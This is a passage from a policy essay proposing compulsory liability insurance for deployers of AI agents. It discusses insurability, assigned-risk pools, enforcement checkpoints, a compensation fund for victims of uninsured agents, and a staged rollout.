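| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Untested systems may fail systematically |
| Maximum possible loss (failed) | A worst case it can afford | One fault can disrupt many services |
| Average loss (failed) | A typical claim it can predict and afford | Losses can be large and vary by use |
| Frequency | Enough claims to estimate a rate | Few records so far |
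| Information (failed) | Knowledge close to the customer's own | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers will pay | Uncertainty makes cover dear for small firms |
| Limits | A maximum payout that suits both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
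| Legality | Clear law on what it is insuring | Copyright, liability and AI rules keep changing |

CSIS illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the problem for agents, because the settlement concerned copied books rather than a system's mistake. An insurer that covers only AI agents handling refunds would never receive such a claim.

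The Geneva Association found that older AI systems with narrow tasks are fairly insurable. A refund agent with a $500 payment cap is much like them. A legislator can therefore make agents easier to insure by starting with narrow jobs, although the pool described in the previous section would still be needed to cover losses from a fault in a shared model.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, think this worry is overdone. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. They may well be right, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. If the AI market takes as long, it might not be ready until the 2040s, so a legislator who imposes a duty next year cannot rely on it.

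### Ways to secure supply

The simplest approach is to phase in the duty by type of use, with modest limits at first. The duty could apply first to agents that send clients' money or read bank details, with a minimum limit of $1 million. Several insurers already sell policies with higher limits.

However, $1 million of cover is too little to make the property manager hire an engineer. Compulsory insurance for fire alarms may have to wait until the insurance market is larger. Until then, a regulator could require the engineer directly.

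Insurers may not design a policy until they know that customers will have to buy it, so waiting to impose the duty until enough cover is on sale, as Faure and Li suggest, may not work. A statute could solve this by setting out the required terms and a start date a year ahead. The duty would begin on that date only if, say, three unrelated insurers were selling the policy.

Even in a healthy market, insurers will refuse some applicants. American states dealt with this in motor insurance by creating assigned-risk plans, which divide rejected drivers among insurers in proportion to market share. Under a similar plan for AI agents, an insurer with 30 percent of the market would have to take 60 out of 200 rejected deployers. Some states instead run a pool for rejected drivers, and all insurers share its profits and losses.

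These schemes can go badly wrong if politicians hold their prices down. By the late 1980s New Jersey's pool covered about half the state's drivers and had a deficit of more than $3 billion. A pool for agents should charge more than the ordinary market and turn away deployers that refuse basic safeguards, such as a payment cap. Otherwise it would keep the most dangerous agents running at other customers' expense.

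China is using state support to increase the supply of cover. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. CSIS reports that the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves and name three pilot regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells generative AI cover for claims over intellectual property, likeness and reputation. Premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry.

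The guidelines aim mainly to speed up technology adoption. PICC's policy covers what AI produces, but not payments an agent sends to a thief. State money can bring insurers into a market sooner, but if it also makes cover cheap for careless deployers, it removes their reason to improve. A government could instead pay part of insurers' start-up costs, such as testing and collecting data, and let premiums reflect the risk.

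### Small deployers and large rivals

The cost will be hardest on small firms. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 70 percent of medium-sized and large firms said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for generative AI cover, but fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms did. The association warns that these figures look surprisingly high.

Part of the cost of insurance, such as the insurer's cost of assessing an applicant, does not depend on risk. For illustration, suppose the self-employed bookkeeper's agent saves her $5,000 a year and causes $600 of expected claims. If the insurer spends $300 on a short online application, she pays about $900 and keeps the agent. If it spends $5,000 on an inspection, she would have to pay about $5,600, so she gives up the agent even though it saves her far more than its expected claims. A large accounting firm could easily absorb the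 same $5,000.

Large companies have other advantages. A bank can skip insurance by proving that it has the assets to pay claims. Microsoft, Google and Meta already own "captives", subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A large AI company could also sell agents with cover included, which a small software firm might be unable to match. The retailer might then choose the larger supplier to avoid having to find an insurer.

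A simple standard policy would help, as would group policies arranged by trade associations. A statute could also exempt agents that cannot do much harm, such as those whose spending a bank caps at $1,000 a month. But some small firms should leave the market, as many of the worst drillers did in Texas. The regulator need not worry when the premium drives out firms with dangerous agents, but it should worry if safe operators are leaving because of paperwork.

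### Checking who has insurance

Police cameras can check a passing car's number plate against a database of insurance policies. AI agents have no equivalent of a number plate, or of a public road where they can be checked. The draft rule creates a register, but the deployers most likely to skip insurance are also the most likely to skip registration, so someone other than the registrar has to ask for proof of insurance.

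| Checkpoint | What it could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business licence or tax return | A list of risky agents and their policy numbers | Firms that lie and firms based abroad |
| Banks and payment networks | A policy number before software can send payments | Data leaks, fire alarms and agents that use a person's login |
| Cloud and model suppliers | A policy number for business accounts that run risky agents | Models on the deployer's own computers |
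| Procurement contracts | Proof of cover before a supplier gets work | Firms that sell to the public |

Asking about cover on licence applications and tax returns would reach the most businesses, but it depends on honest answers. Britain enforces employers' liability insurance with inspectors, who can ask to see a certificate, and fines of up to £2,500 for each day without cover. Customers can check their suppliers at lower cost. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot show the right insurance, so governments and large companies could require the certificates they already request to show cover for AI agents too.

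Model suppliers seem well placed to check for insurance because so few of them dominate the market, but they should only confirm that a policy exists. A supplier may see that an agent can call a payment tool without knowing whether the bank limits it to $50 or $5 million. A supplier that sells its own agents could also use more detailed checks to learn about competitors or delay them. A regulator should hear appeals from customers that a supplier cuts off.

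One deployer can fall into several of these gaps at once. If the bookkeeper runs a downloaded model at home and lets it use her own bank login, neither the bank nor any model supplier will notice. She has no large customers who would ask her for a certificate. She would face the question only on her tax return, and she might not realise that her software counts as an agent.

The duty to insure is harder to enforce against foreign deployers. Oil ports are a useful model because they can demand proof of insurance from any ship, wherever its owner lives. Banks could similarly require proof from a foreign business before it takes payments from local customers through an agent. This would not stop an agent abroad from breaking into a local company's computers, because the agent could do that without dealing with anyone who checks for insurance.

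### Paying the victims of uninsured agents

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers set up in 1946, compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. It can then pursue the uninsured driver for the money. Every motor insurer must belong to the Bureau and pay a levy based on its premiums. The Bureau has recently handled more than 20,000 claims a year, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain has some 40 million licensed vehicles, so every £100 million of that cost is about £2.50 per vehicle.

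The levy is affordable because nearly everyone pays it. The Bureau has estimated that about 300,000 uninsured vehicles are on the road on a typical day, which is less than 1 percent of the total. A fund for agents would begin with far worse compliance. Let u be the share of deployers without insurance, k the cost of claims against an average uninsured deployer divided by the cost against an average insured one, and r the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims. The levy, as a share of premiums, has to be:

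r × k × u ÷ (1 − u)

Suppose insurers spend 60 percent of premiums on claims, and uninsured deployers cause one and a half times as much harm as insured ones. If 1 percent of deployers had no insurance, the levy would add about $180 to the retailer's $20,000 premium. At 13 percent, the average uninsured rate for American drivers in the earlier study, it would add about $2,700. If half had no insurance, it would add $18,000, and many of the insured half would be tempted to drop their cover too.

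A fund for agents therefore should not rely on premiums alone in its early years. A small charge on business spending with model suppliers would also collect money from many uninsured deployers, though it would miss those who use downloaded models and would include firms that use models only to draft newsletters. The government could lend the fund money at first. The fund would also need a limit on what it pays for any one fault, with the shared pool paying the rest, because a single bad update could otherwise empty the fund.

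Fraud would be a bigger risk for an agent fund than it is on the roads. When nobody can identify the vehicle, the Bureau generally pays for property damage only if someone also suffered a significant injury, because a driver could damage their own car and blame an unknown vehicle. Most losses from agents are financial, so the same rule would exclude nearly all of them. The fund could instead require a police report and bank records, and pay only part of the loss when nobody can identify the deployer. It would still have to turn away some real victims who could not show that an agent was involved.

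### A staged start

The duty could begin in three stages. The thresholds here are suggestions, and a regulator should revise them as figures come in.

| Stage | Who must act | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deployers register risky agents; insurers declare whether existing policies cover them | Spot checks find at least 80 percent of risky agents on the register, and three unrelated insurers sell the required policy |
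| 2 | Deployers whose agents handle other people's money or bank details carry $1 million of cover | For two years, under 10 percent of deployers are uninsured and under 10 percent need the assigned-risk pool |
| 3 | Deployers whose agents control safety equipment carry higher limits | Regular review of limits as agents gain new powers |

Insurers have already made a declaration like the one in the first stage. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its members to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, phasing in the change from January 2020. Some insurers will respond by excluding AI, but their customers will at least learn of the exclusion before an accident. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms believed they already had cover for generative AI.

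Trout and colleagues also want regulators to collect data on the number of AI policies in force, the premiums and the share of premiums spent on claims, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Any of three results should halt the rollout. If the pool held more than a quarter of deployers, the ordinary market would have failed to supply the cover. If insurers spent less than 40 percent of premiums on claims for three years running, cover would probably be too expensive, although a scheme facing rare, very large losses will have some years when insurers pay out little. If half of all claims took longer than the 30-day deadline, victims would be getting little benefit from the premiums deployers pay.

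None of these figures would show whether the duty made agents safer. To test that, the regulator could deliberately create the kind of timing difference that arose by accident and made the Texas study possible. It could randomly assign each registered deployer a month within the first year for its duty to insure to begin, and require all deployers to report incidents from the first day. For part of that year, some deployers would have to insure while similar ones did not. If the insured group had no fewer harmful incidents for the same amount of work, the legislator would have little reason to expect the scheme to do more than provide compensation.
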